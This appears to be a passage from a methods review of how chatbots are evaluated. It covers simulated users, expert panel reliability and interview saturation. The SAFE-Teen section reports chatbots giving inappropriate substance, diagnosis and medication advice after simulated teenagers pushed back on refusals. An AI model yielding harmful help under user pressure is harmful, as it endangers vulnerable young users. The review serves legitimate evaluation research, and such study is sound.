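*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only the retail tasks and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It first ran all 115 tasks with different models simulating the customer. The chatbot succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two developers used different simulators, a nine-point difference could easily decide whose chatbot looks better.

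They then gave 18 of the tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, four tasks each. With the American participants, the chatbot succeeded 39.0% of the time on moderately difficult tasks, compared with 60% in the simulation. But on the hardest tasks it succeeded 30.8% of the time, although it had never succeeded with simulated users. The second result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who report mainly inflated scores.

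The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks explains much of this. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both user and agent, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Because of this selection, the simulated success rate on the hardest tasks is 0%, and a single success with a person makes it an underestimate. On the easiest tasks the simulated rate is 100%, so any error must be an overestimate.

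Chance also has a large effect on results from only five runs. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, so new simulated runs would probably have produced some successes on the hardest tasks too. Chance explains the other error less well, because the success rate in new runs of the tasks at the 60% level would probably have been closer to the simulator's overall average of 68%, and so further from the 39.0% with people. However, three tasks per level is a small sample.

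The two studies also report their results at different levels of detail. By design, the simulated success rate averages 50% across the six levels. For American participants who spoke Standard American English, the chatbot's average was 50.6%, even though the simulated and human results differed by an average of 11.7 points per level, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The headline comparison by Zhou and colleagues averages over all 165 tasks, which can likewise hide tasks on which the simulation was too pessimistic. Simulated users can thus make a chatbot look better overall and still fail at tasks that some people complete.

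The fit was worse for other groups. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the chatbot succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average error rose to 20.3 points. The difference in success between the two dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants under 35, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, 18.9 in India, and 18.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, which can't fit groups with different success rates equally well.

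Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would mostly correct the chatbot's mistakes, and might not notice how badly it handles users who misunderstand it or do only part of what it asks.

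### Whether realistic conversations predict results

Customer service tasks have an outcome that a computer can check. Most conversations don't, so researchers often judge a simulator by whether its conversations look real. They usually show people the conversations one at a time, which can miss problems with the set as a whole. For example, a hundred polite conversations may each be believable, but a hundred real ones would have included some angry users.

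In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole collections of conversations. They took about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including mental health, from two public collections and summarised what each user had wanted. Seven simulators then pursued the same goals with a chatbot. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features, such as length, emotion, feedback to the chatbot and personal information.

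Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. Every general-purpose model simulating a user wrote at least twice as many, and one version of GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102. The simulated users also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more. All three models tested with a persona that suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, differed even more from real users in the personal information they revealed. The models probably mention whatever is in their description, while a real person with diabetes may see no reason to bring it up.

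UserLM, the model that sometimes took the customer service agent's role by mistake, came closest to real users on most features. Its developers had trained it on one of the two collections, which gave it an advantage, but it also had no complicated instructions to follow here. A simulator can therefore suit one kind of test and not another. Even UserLM ended conversations unrealistically, and it did not reproduce real users' tendency to express sadness more often when writing songs than when looking for music. Liu and colleagues made every simulated conversation last at least four turns and cut it off after ten, so their simulations could not include users who give up after one reply.

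The most convincing simulated patients so far come from *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026). The team studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator that separately controls the patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

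This is strong evidence that the text is realistic, but it doesn't show that a chatbot will do equally well with real patients. Suppose half the conversations are real, and a tenth of real patients never mention their main symptom, while every simulated patient does. A judge who recognised all the patients who left out the symptom as real, and called all the rest simulated, would be right about 10% of the real conversations and 100% of the simulated ones, which is 55% overall. If the chatbot gives correct advice to 90% of patients who mention the symptom and to none who don't, it would score 90% in the simulation and 81% with real patients. An accuracy of 55% therefore can't rule out such a gap. Ordinary judges would probably miss many of the unusual patients, so their accuracy could be even lower with the same gap.

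Matos and colleagues had five simulated patient personas present 1,164 cases to four language models. Clinicians had graded the urgency of each case. A persona's communication style could significantly change how urgent a model rated a case. A chatbot's average score therefore depends on how many of the simulated patients are articulate and how many are vague or upset, even if each one is realistic. To predict results in real use, researchers need realistic proportions of these patients as well as believable text.

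### Simulated patients in mental health tests

Researchers have good reasons to test mental health chatbots with simulated users. An untested chatbot could harm someone with depression, and the illness makes long studies hard to complete, as Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*.

VERA-MH uses simulated users to measure how safely a chatbot responds to people who may be suicidal. Bentley and colleagues used an early version with ten personas. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100. The team, mostly staff of the mental health company Spring Health, rejected fixed scripts because they can't adapt to the chatbot's replies, and human actors because of cost and ethical concerns. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A second language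 model then judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, directed the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. Testing one company's chatbot costs about $220.

The first simulated users were unrealistic. They wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, described their feelings between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told the model to match the persona's way of speaking and to leave once the persona would no longer expect anything useful. After that, many conversations ended in apparent frustration. This is closer to how people behave, but the model did it only after the researchers gave it these instructions.

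The choice of personas is harder to correct. Clinicians decided that 30% should have a high risk of suicide, 30% a medium risk, 30% a low risk and 10% none. This gives enough dangerous cases to study, but the results don't show how often a chatbot fails among ordinary users. Within each risk group, the team assigned the other traits at random and independently. Social isolation, for example, should be about as common among personas with no risk as among those at high risk. Isolation is a warning sign in real life, but in this test it has almost no validity as a cue, in Brunswik's terms, so a chatbot gains nothing by taking it seriously. Drawing the traits from patient data, in the combinations found there, would solve this.

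*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a simulated user with the control of a script. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message and checkpoints that set what the teenager reveals or tries to achieve next. The simulator works towards each checkpoint but words its messages in response to the chatbot. When the chatbot refuses a request, for instance, the researchers copy the conversation and have the teenager accept the refusal in one copy and keep pressing in another. The copies are identical up to that point, so the teenager's reaction explains any consistent difference afterwards.

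The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back, the chatbots became more likely to give inappropriate help with substance misuse (by 11.9 percentage points), offer a mental health diagnosis (11.8) and give unsuitable advice about medication (9.7). A fixed script could hardly have tested this, because it would have included objections to refusals that some chatbots never made. The method is also limited, because a chatbot that never refuses a request drops out of the comparison.

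The overall failure rates were 43.3% without special instructions and 24.9% when the chatbot had been told that the user was a teenager and how to keep them safe. But Mock and colleagues counted a failure if the chatbot broke a rule in any of a scenario's roughly nine versions. In the conversations that compared accepting and declining outside help, the rates without the instructions were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively. The 43.3% rate is useful for finding weaknesses but shouldn't be read as the share of conversations that go wrong.

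Clinicians thought the simulated teenagers were fairly realistic, but no adolescents checked them. Clinicians may also judge by the wrong standard, since people are usually more direct with a chatbot than in therapy, as Belli and colleagues point out.

The Kira study is the clearest warning that simulated users can be unrealistically cooperative. Its chatbot delivers behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. GPT-4o played both the chatbot and 48 simulated users, and ten psychotherapists or advanced trainees assessed the sessions. They gave the users 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty. The users readily came up with pleasant activities, whereas one expert said a real patient often starts with "I don't know any activities".

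The chatbot's messages scored 5.90 out of 6 for safety. The descriptions of the personas with severe depression included suicidal thoughts, but none of these personas mentioned them explicitly in a session. Nothing triggered the chatbot's instructions to refer suicidal users to emergency services, so the safety score does not measure how the chatbot handles a crisis.

The stopping rule produced another misleading result. A session ended when the chatbot had completed its programme or after 100 turns, and the simulated user could not leave. The chatbot completed all seven phases of the treatment in every session, which shows that it can follow the programme but not that patients would stay until the end. In the two worst sessions, the chatbot lost track of the treatment with less obliging users, one of whom kept asking for general advice while the other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?"

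Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend writing dedicated crisis scripts in which the user moves from vague hopelessness to open suicidal thoughts. These scripts bring back some of the rigidity that simulated users were supposed to remove, but researchers testing how a chatbot responds to a disclosure have to make sure that the disclosure happens.

### Uses and the human checks they need

Simulated users are most useful for finding failures. If a chatbot helps a simulated teenager hide self-harm, the reply is real even if the teenager was not entirely convincing. Clinicians should confirm that the reply is harmful, and people like the intended users should confirm that someone might write the messages that prompted it. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, and researchers should at least read the transcripts to see whether the dangerous situation came up.

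Simulated users also suit experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the chatbot's instructions or the user's reaction to a refusal. Researchers can repeat a few of the comparisons with real people to check whether the effect goes in the same direction. Where that would be too dangerous, they can look for similar moments in donated conversations or company records, although these can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

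To rank chatbots, Zhou and colleagues suggest running all the tasks with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every subject. Researchers should report whether the ranking stays the same. Agreement among several simulators can't replace this check, because they may all be too cooperative in the same way. The results for different dialects are a reason to recruit participants with varied writing styles.

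Simulated users alone can't show how often a chatbot will fail in real use. Researchers need records of ordinary use or a supervised trial with the chatbot's intended users to measure that. Simulated users also can't yet show what people will do with a chatbot's advice. The simulated patients in the Oxford experiment didn't predict how well people would name the illness, and Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found a similar problem with a simpler decision. They used an earlier experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The closest of the open language models they tested in place of people still differed from people by 22.5 percentage points on average, and one never relied on the AI at all. These models were fairly small, and newer ones may do better,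 but until someone shows that they do, researchers have to ask people what they decided.

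## What a small expert panel can and cannot measure

Researchers usually ask a few professionals to judge a chatbot's replies, whether a script, a language model or a person writes the user's messages. How many experts they need depends on the panel's task. When the task is scoring replies, the number of transcripts often matters more than the number of experts.

### Four jobs for a panel

A panel can set the standard for a good reply, score replies, explain what is good or bad about them, or find failures that nobody had thought to list.

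Two experts can write a standard but can't show that their profession accepts it. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, listed the key points of safe advice for 40 questions about eating and drinking with braces or aligners. By their standard, telling a patient that cutting hard food into small pieces "is safer" is potentially harmful, because very hard food can still damage the braces. Other dentists might consider that reply acceptable. To find out, researchers would need to ask dentists with different training and habits, or check the reply against an established clinical guideline.

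Scoring a chatbot requires many replies, because their quality varies from question to question, and raters who know enough about each criterion. In *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* (2024), Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues had eight experts score a chatbot's answers for two invented patients. Three managed screening programmes, one was a genetic counsellor, and the other four were researchers, two of them also clinicians. All eight rated the chatbot's accuracy on genetics (3.63 out of 5 on average) and on the screening programme itself (3.25). A programme manager probably knows more about the programme and a genetic counsellor more about genetics, but the averages give their scores equal weight.

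A small panel is best suited to explaining why experts judge a response as they do. In the therapist study, a score for tone could have shown that the panel was split over the phrase "social anxiety", but not that some therapists took the phrase as a diagnosis. To find such reasons, researchers need experts who differ in their approach to therapy, and enough time to talk to each of them.

Finding unlisted failures depends on having many varied transcripts. If a serious failure occurs in 5% of conversations, six transcripts have only a 26% chance of containing it, while 60 have a 95% chance. Extra readers can help only if the failure is in the transcripts. If each expert then has a 30% chance of spotting it, two experts have a 51% chance between them and 17 are almost certain to find it.

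### What experts expect and what users do

When experts rate a chatbot's reply as helpful, they are predicting its effect on someone else. In *Initial testing of the College Parent Guide*, Trager, Hatch and colleagues (2026) asked for this prediction directly. Seventeen researchers tested a chatbot that advises parents about college students' drinking, and rated how much a student would benefit or suffer if a parent followed its advice. Sixteen of them considered the chatbot reliable and safe. No parents tested it, so the study can't show whether parents would follow the advice or whether students would drink less. Trager and colleagues treat the expert review as a first step before testing with parents.

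Experts and users don't always value the same things. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants read chatbot advice about abuse that involves technology and rated how confident they would be in following it and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between replies that experts had called perfect and the rest. Participants were most confident about advice from the chatbot Aimee, which had written only two of the 22 perfect replies in the analysis, compared with ten by GPT.

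In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts and a group of users gave mostly high marks to computer-generated lifestyle advice, but the experts' written remarks were more critical. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots. One, Verity, declined to prescribe medication, and several participants saw little value in a consultation without a prescription. They often took advice to rest as doing nothing. A 54% majority preferred the other chatbot, Max, but a majority that small could be due to chance.

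The experts may still be right despite these disagreements, since a patient may want a tablet that won't help or feel confident about following bad advice. But correct advice does little good if the patient dismisses it. Experts can better judge whether a reply is medically sound, while users know better whether they understand it and would act on it. Researchers have to follow users over time to find out whether their health improves.

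Stand-ins for users don't solve this problem. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses* (Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues, 2026) covers replies to adolescents and young adults with melanoma, a skin cancer. To approximate a patient's view, two medical students scored the replies for empathy. The students may have been close in age to many of the patients, but their reactions can't show how a reply feels to someone afraid that their cancer will spread.

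### Why an average can hide disagreement

Jafarnia and colleagues collected 75 replies by putting five questions to three chatbots five times each. Two physicians scored the replies for quality, and two students scored them for empathy. The researchers averaged each pair of scores. They did not calculate how well the raters agreed, because they thought estimates of agreement from two raters could be unstable and misleading.

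The published averages can hide disagreement between the two physicians. ChatGPT's five replies about genetics have a mean quality score of 4.50 and a standard deviation of 0.00, so each reply must have averaged exactly 4.5. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, this is possible only if one physician gave a 4 and the other a 5. They therefore disagreed on all five replies, but the table shows no variation. A one-point difference is small, but an average of 4 could come from two 4s or from a 3 and a 5, and readers of the table can't tell which.

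For four of the five questions, Copilot and Gemini have the same means and standard deviations on both empathy scales, to two decimal places. This is probably a copying error, and it makes any comparison of the two chatbots' empathy unreliable.

Two raters are too few to show how physicians in general would score the replies. But with 75 replies, the researchers could have reported how often these two physicians agreed and how much their scores differed. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the problem if two raters are too few for a stable measure of agreement.

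The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies that get the same score from both raters. It can be misleading when one score is much more common than the others. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan had two dentists mark 160 replies as potentially harmful or not, and both marked the same six as harmful. If one dentist had missed half of those six, the two would still have agreed on 157 of the 160 replies, or 98.13%.

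Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. In the example, two people who marked six and three replies at random would agree on 94.52% of all replies on average. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, or (98.13 − 94.52) / (100 − 94.52), which is 0.66. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers still report only the percentage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines how AI evaluations report agreement, gives the example of a study that had 40 contractors rank replies and reported 72–77% agreement without correcting for chance.

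The two dentists agreed on all six, for a kappa of 1, and agreed closely on quality. But they were the study's authors and had reviewed the scoring rules before they started, so other dentists might agree less. Their agreement shows that two people can apply these rules consistently, but the rules themselves could still be wrong.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Experts agree much less about replies on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight criteria, each on a five-point scale. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

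The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from random error. The correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

The correlation can be low even when raters differ by only half a point, because there is little real variation to detect if most replies are of similar quality. But the psychiatrists differed widely on whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

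In interviews, the experts explained why their scores differed. Expert C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If one expert gives a reply a 4 and the other gives it a 2, the average is 3, which neither would have given.

Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels can't resolve such disagreement because it comes from different clinical philosophies. A larger panel would give a more stable average, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. A clearer rule might make the scores agree, since anyone can check whether a reply contains that reminder, but the psychiatrists could still disagree about whether the rule is good. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, so the study shows that such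 disagreement occurs but not how common it is.

The three psychiatrists also disagreed about dangerous cases. Their scores for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.598 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention disorders. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations divided them slightly more (0.602), although the abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics.

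### What averaging more raters achieves

If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three psychiatrists and a single-rater value of 0.295, this gives 0.56, which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for the average.

With enough raters, the average score can look very reliable even when individual raters agree poorly. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated counselling conversations in Japanese in which AI played both counsellor and client. Across five measures, reliability ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 for a single expert's scores and from 0.30 to 0.84 for the average. The figures for the average assume that all 15 experts rated every conversation, but only eight to ten did. If a single rater's reliability is 0.20, the average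 would have a reliability of 0.79 with 15 raters but 0.69 with nine.

A high reliability value for the panel's average score means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of experts, would probably score the same transcripts similarly. The single-rater value indicates whether individual experts share a standard. Both values describe only how experts would judge these transcripts, not whether the chatbot would do equally well in other conversations.

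### Raters and transcripts are separate samples

A study in which experts score transcripts samples both experts and transcripts. More experts give a better idea of what the profession thinks of the transcripts, while more transcripts give a better idea of what the chatbot does.

Brunswik objected that psychologists sampled people but not situations, and Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) made a similar objection about words. Suppose participants read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats only the participants as a sample, a significant result shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because some of these verbs may happen to be hard. To support the general claim, the analysis must treat the words as a sample too.

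Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012). Social psychologists often show many participants the same few photographs or stories. Judd and his colleagues showed that ignoring the differences between these materials can produce far too many false positives, and that recruiting more participants doesn't solve the problem. They recommended statistical models that treat both people and materials as samples.

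For a chatbot's mean score, a short formula shows how much each sample matters. If every rater scores every transcript, the variance of the mean is

σ²(raters) / *R* + σ²(transcripts) / *T* + σ²(residual) / (*R* × *T*)

Here *R* is the number of raters and *T* is the number of transcripts. The rater variance measures how much raters differ in strictness, and the transcript variance measures how much transcripts differ in quality. The residual variance covers one rater's particular reaction to one transcript, along with random error. The table sets all three variances to 1 only for illustration, since the therapist study doesn't report them.

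| Raters | Transcripts | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 0.235 | 0.49 |
| 34 | 6 | 0.201 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 12 | 0.147 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 0.167 | 0.41 |

Doubling the raters reduces the variance by 15%, while doubling the transcripts reduces it by 38%. Twelve transcripts rated by 17 therapists give a more precise result than six transcripts rated by any number of therapists.

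With 17 raters and six transcripts, doubling the raters helps more than doubling the transcripts if the rater variance is more than about 2.8 times (17/6) the transcript variance. This could happen with a criterion like the one on a chatbot's limits, where psychiatrist C's average was 1.69 points below A's. Researchers therefore need a pilot study to estimate both variances before they decide whether to recruit more experts or collect more conversations.

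### How few transcripts each chatbot had

The table overstates the precision of the therapist study, because the panel's six transcripts came from three chatbots, with one transcript per chatbot for each of two scenarios. The variance of one chatbot's mean is therefore 0.588 under the same assumed variances. Doubling the number of therapists to 34 would reduce it to 0.544, while doubling the number of transcripts per chatbot to four would reduce it to 0.324.

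Each chatbot had only one transcript for the crisis scenario, so researchers can't estimate how much its responses vary between runs, which is the variance that matters most. The therapists' preference for ChatGPT's transcript was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT usually handles such a crisis better than Pi or Replika. In another run, Pi might have given the number of a crisis line and ranked first.

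Adding therapists would improve a ranking even less than it would improve a mean score. Each therapist ranked all three chatbots, so a strict therapist and a lenient one can produce the same ranking, but differences between runs can still affect it.

Trager and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Each of their 17 experts pasted the same four prompts into the chatbot and rated the replies, so the study has 17 replies to each prompt. The averages therefore reflect some of the chatbot's random variation, although they cover only four prompts. But readers can't separate differences between experts from differences between replies. For the first prompt, one expert called the reply mostly incorrect, while the median rating was "completely accurate". That expert may have been stricter or may have received a worse reply.

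The researchers later checked standardised replies from eight of the experts, including every reply the experts had rated harmful or somewhat harmful. Two reviewers found no unsafe advice or serious factual errors. They looked only for these two faults, and nobody had asked the experts which statements worried them. The check makes an obvious danger unlikely, but it doesn't show that the experts' concerns were unfounded.

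In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated each chatbot's replies to 222 questions. Claude averaged 4.02 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.99. If the ratings were independent, the standard error would be about 0.07, compared with 0.40 for six questions. Llama's average of 3.38 was significantly lower than the others', but the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, which averaged 3.75, was not significant. A panel that reads only a few transcripts is very unlikely to detect a difference of that size.

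*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal infection, to five chatbots. All five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading advice, but even 61 questions left the estimated rates too imprecise to show whether the chatbots differed in safety. The researchers say their results don't establish a stable ranking or show what users would understand, and they call for repeated runs and tests with users.

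### What authors should disclose

Readers can judge these limits only if authors describe both samples. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, covers most of what readers need. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team developed it after reviewing 137 such studies. Fewer than 40% of these reported basic facts such as the test date or the number of chat sessions. The team then surveyed 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and patients, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final 12 items.

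For the chatbot's side, CHART asks authors to report:

- the model, its version, and how and when they accessed it
- the prompts, who wrote them, and whether each went into a separate chat
- every reply the chatbot gave
- how they chose the sample size, and any test of whether the replies were reproducible

Authors should define a successful reply, give the number and background of the evaluators on the panel, and state whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. They should also report whether patients or members of the public took part. The accompanying explanation, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), warns that results from clinician raters may generalise less well if the chatbot's intended users are patients.

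The explanation defines the sample as the number of independent responses from chatbots or clinicians, and under CHART, authors report the evaluators separately. The 17 therapists are therefore part of the sample when they answer the scripted messages themselves, but they are evaluators when they comment on the chatbots. The sample they evaluate is six conversations, because each reply in a conversation depends on the earlier ones and so doesn't count as an independent response.

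No CHART item requires authors to report agreement between raters. The explanation mentions agreement only as something authors might measure, so authors can satisfy the checklist and still publish only averages. The simplest remedy is to publish every rater's score for every reply, which would let readers calculate agreement themselves and notice errors such as duplicated scores.

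## What saturation means and how it is measured

The therapist study reports reaching saturation with 17 people. Saturation can mean that further interviews bring up no new topics, no new views on a familiar topic, or no new insights for a theory, and these take different numbers of interviews to reach. When participants are much alike and answer the same questions, about nine to 17 interviews usually produce most of the codes, but understanding what participants mean can take 24 or more.

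### From building a theory to counting codes

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "saturation" in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method for building a theory from interviews and observations. The theory consists of categories and the links between them. One category might be therapists' trust in chatbots, and its properties would include what the trust depends on and how they lose it. A category reaches saturation when researchers find no more data with which they "can develop properties of the category" (quoted in Saunders et al., 2018).

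Glaser and Strauss used saturation to decide whom to interview next. Suppose the first few therapists, all in private practice, say they would trust a chatbot more if a person could quickly step in when it makes a mistake. The researcher would then look for therapists with more or less help nearby, such as staff on a hospital ward and counsellors who work alone on a crisis line at night. Once new groups stop changing the account of trust, the researcher moves on to groups that can say more about another category. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, add that researchers who work this way deliberately search for extreme variations of each concept. They therefore treat a category as saturated only when looking for exceptions no longer changes their account of it.

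Most researchers who claim saturation today stop interviewing when the answers begin to repeat, without trying to build a theory. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) point out in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* that researchers who use saturation outside grounded theory often separate it from the cycle of sampling and analysis. A team can then recruit everyone in the same way, hear similar things from similar people, and claim saturation without having looked for anyone who might disagree.

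The looser idea has several versions. Data saturation comes when new interviews mostly repeat what earlier participants said. Code saturation comes when interviews stop producing new codes and the codebook, the list of codes with their definitions, stops changing. Meaning saturation comes when further interviews reveal no new aspects of the existing codes. *Saturation in qualitative research* (2024) links data saturation to data collection, and code and meaning saturation to analysis. But many authors use "data", "thematic" and "code" saturation for the same thing, so readers have to check what a study counted.

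### Hearing an idea and understanding it

An invented example shows why the difference between codes and meaning matters. A team asks therapists about chatbots for people with anxiety. The first therapist says that a chatbot is available at three in the morning, when no therapist is, and the team creates the code "always available". Most of the other therapists mention this too, but the code no longer counts as new.

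The fifth therapist, however, thinks that people who can get reassurance at any hour may never learn to wait for anxiety to pass. The ninth would recommend a chatbot only while the therapist is on holiday. The fourteenth has a client who talks everything through with a chatbot at night and then has nothing left to say in the session. All these remarks fit under "always available", so the team would count no new codes after the first interview. If it had stopped after four interviews, it would have reported that therapists value constant availability and missed that some consider it harmful.

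The team could also have given each of these views its own code, such as "reassurance seeking" or "holiday cover". New codes would then have kept appearing until at least the fourteenth interview. Guest and colleagues know of researchers whose codebooks contain more than 500 codes, while others draw only four or five themes from a large set of interviews. Two teams with the same transcripts could therefore disagree about whether they had reached saturation.

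### How soon codes appear

Guest and colleagues were among the first to test how many interviews saturation takes. They used 60 interviews, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, with women at high risk of HIV, most of them sex workers. The women talked about how people discuss sex and whether they answer researchers' questions about it honestly. The team analysed the interviews in batches of six and counted the new codes in each batch.

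| Interviews | Country | New codes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ghana | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | Ghana | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | Ghana | 5 | 105 |
| 19–24 | Ghana | 2 | 107 |
| 25–30 | Ghana | 2 | 109 |
| 31–60 | Nigeria | 5 | 114 |

The first six interviews produced 70% of the 114 codes, including 34 of the 36 that the team ended up using most often. The first 12 interviews produced 88%. The researchers concluded that 12 interviews should be enough to understand the common views of a fairly uniform group. Because they worked in batches, they couldn't tell where between the seventh and twelfth interview their codebook had become nearly complete.

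Hennink and colleagues counted codes after each of 25 interviews with HIV-positive veterans at one clinic in Atlanta, 16 of whom had stopped coming to appointments. The first interview produced 24 of the 45 codes, and the first nine produced 41, or 91%. Most changes to the code definitions had also happened by then, so the researchers placed code saturation at nine interviews. When they put the interviews in a random order, the first nine produced 87% of the codes, which suggests that the order made little difference.

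To study meaning saturation, the researchers picked nine of the 45 codes and traced each through all 25 interviews, noting every new aspect. The code "time", which covered things like travel and waiting, was complete after nine interviews. "Disclosure", about telling others of the infection, took 17. "HIV stigma" took 24, because the obvious kinds of stigma came up in early interviews, but shame about oneself and the strain of living with stigma came up only in later ones. New aspects of "responsibility for health" were still appearing in the last interview. Codes that came up in many interviews did not reach meaning saturation any sooner than rarer ones.

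Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation. Seventeen tested saturation on real data and six used statistical models. Excluding a few outliers, the tests on interviews reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 to 13. The outliers include "HIV stigma", which needed 24 interviews, and a study of themes shared across four countries, which needed 20 to 40.

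*Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) gives minimum sample sizes for five kinds of saturation, based on such results.

| Kind of saturation | What researchers want to establish | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Most of the themes in the data | 9 interviews |
| Meaning | The full range of meaning within each theme | 24 interviews |
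| Theoretical | The themes, their variants and how they relate | 20–30 interviews or more |
| Metatheme | Overarching themes across several places | 20–40 interviews per place |
| Salience | The items that matter most to a group | 10 exhaustive lists |

These numbers are less settled than they look. The minimum of nine for themes is the bottom of the range in the review, so most of the tests needed more. The minimum of 24 for meaning comes from a single code, "HIV stigma", in a study with 25 interviews, which left only one interview to show whether anything new would come up. Another code in the same study never reached saturation. The figure for theoretical saturation comes from surveys of the sample sizes at which researchers claimed to have reached it. It starts below the minimum for meaning, even though Wutich and colleagues define theoretical saturation as including a full understanding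 of every theme.

### Similar people and fixed questions

The low numbers come mostly from studies with narrow questions and similar participants. In the West African study, interviewers asked every woman the same questions in the same order, although they followed up on important answers. Guest and colleagues warn that without this structure saturation would be "a moving target", since new questions bring new answers. FHI 360, a health research organisation where two of the field's main authors have worked, makes the same point about unstructured interviews in *Exploring the parameters of “it depends”*. Guest and colleagues also warn against using their result to justify "quick and dirty" research.

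In Hennink and Kaiser's review, 18 of the 22 datasets came from uniform groups, such as patients with one disease, and 14 of the 16 source articles were about health. Hennink and Kaiser therefore don't recommend applying the range of nine to 17 to more varied groups or broader aims.

The evidence that similar people run out of new things to say sooner is thin, though the idea makes sense. Only three of the interview tests in the review used a varied group, and they needed 16, 16 and nine interviews. Wutich and colleagues report that the study across four countries found shared themes sooner in a more varied sample, after 18 interviews compared with 35 to 39 in more uniform ones. Adding a second country to the West African study produced only five more codes. Two of these were existing codes reworded for students in Nigeria who did not call themselves sex workers or their partners clients.

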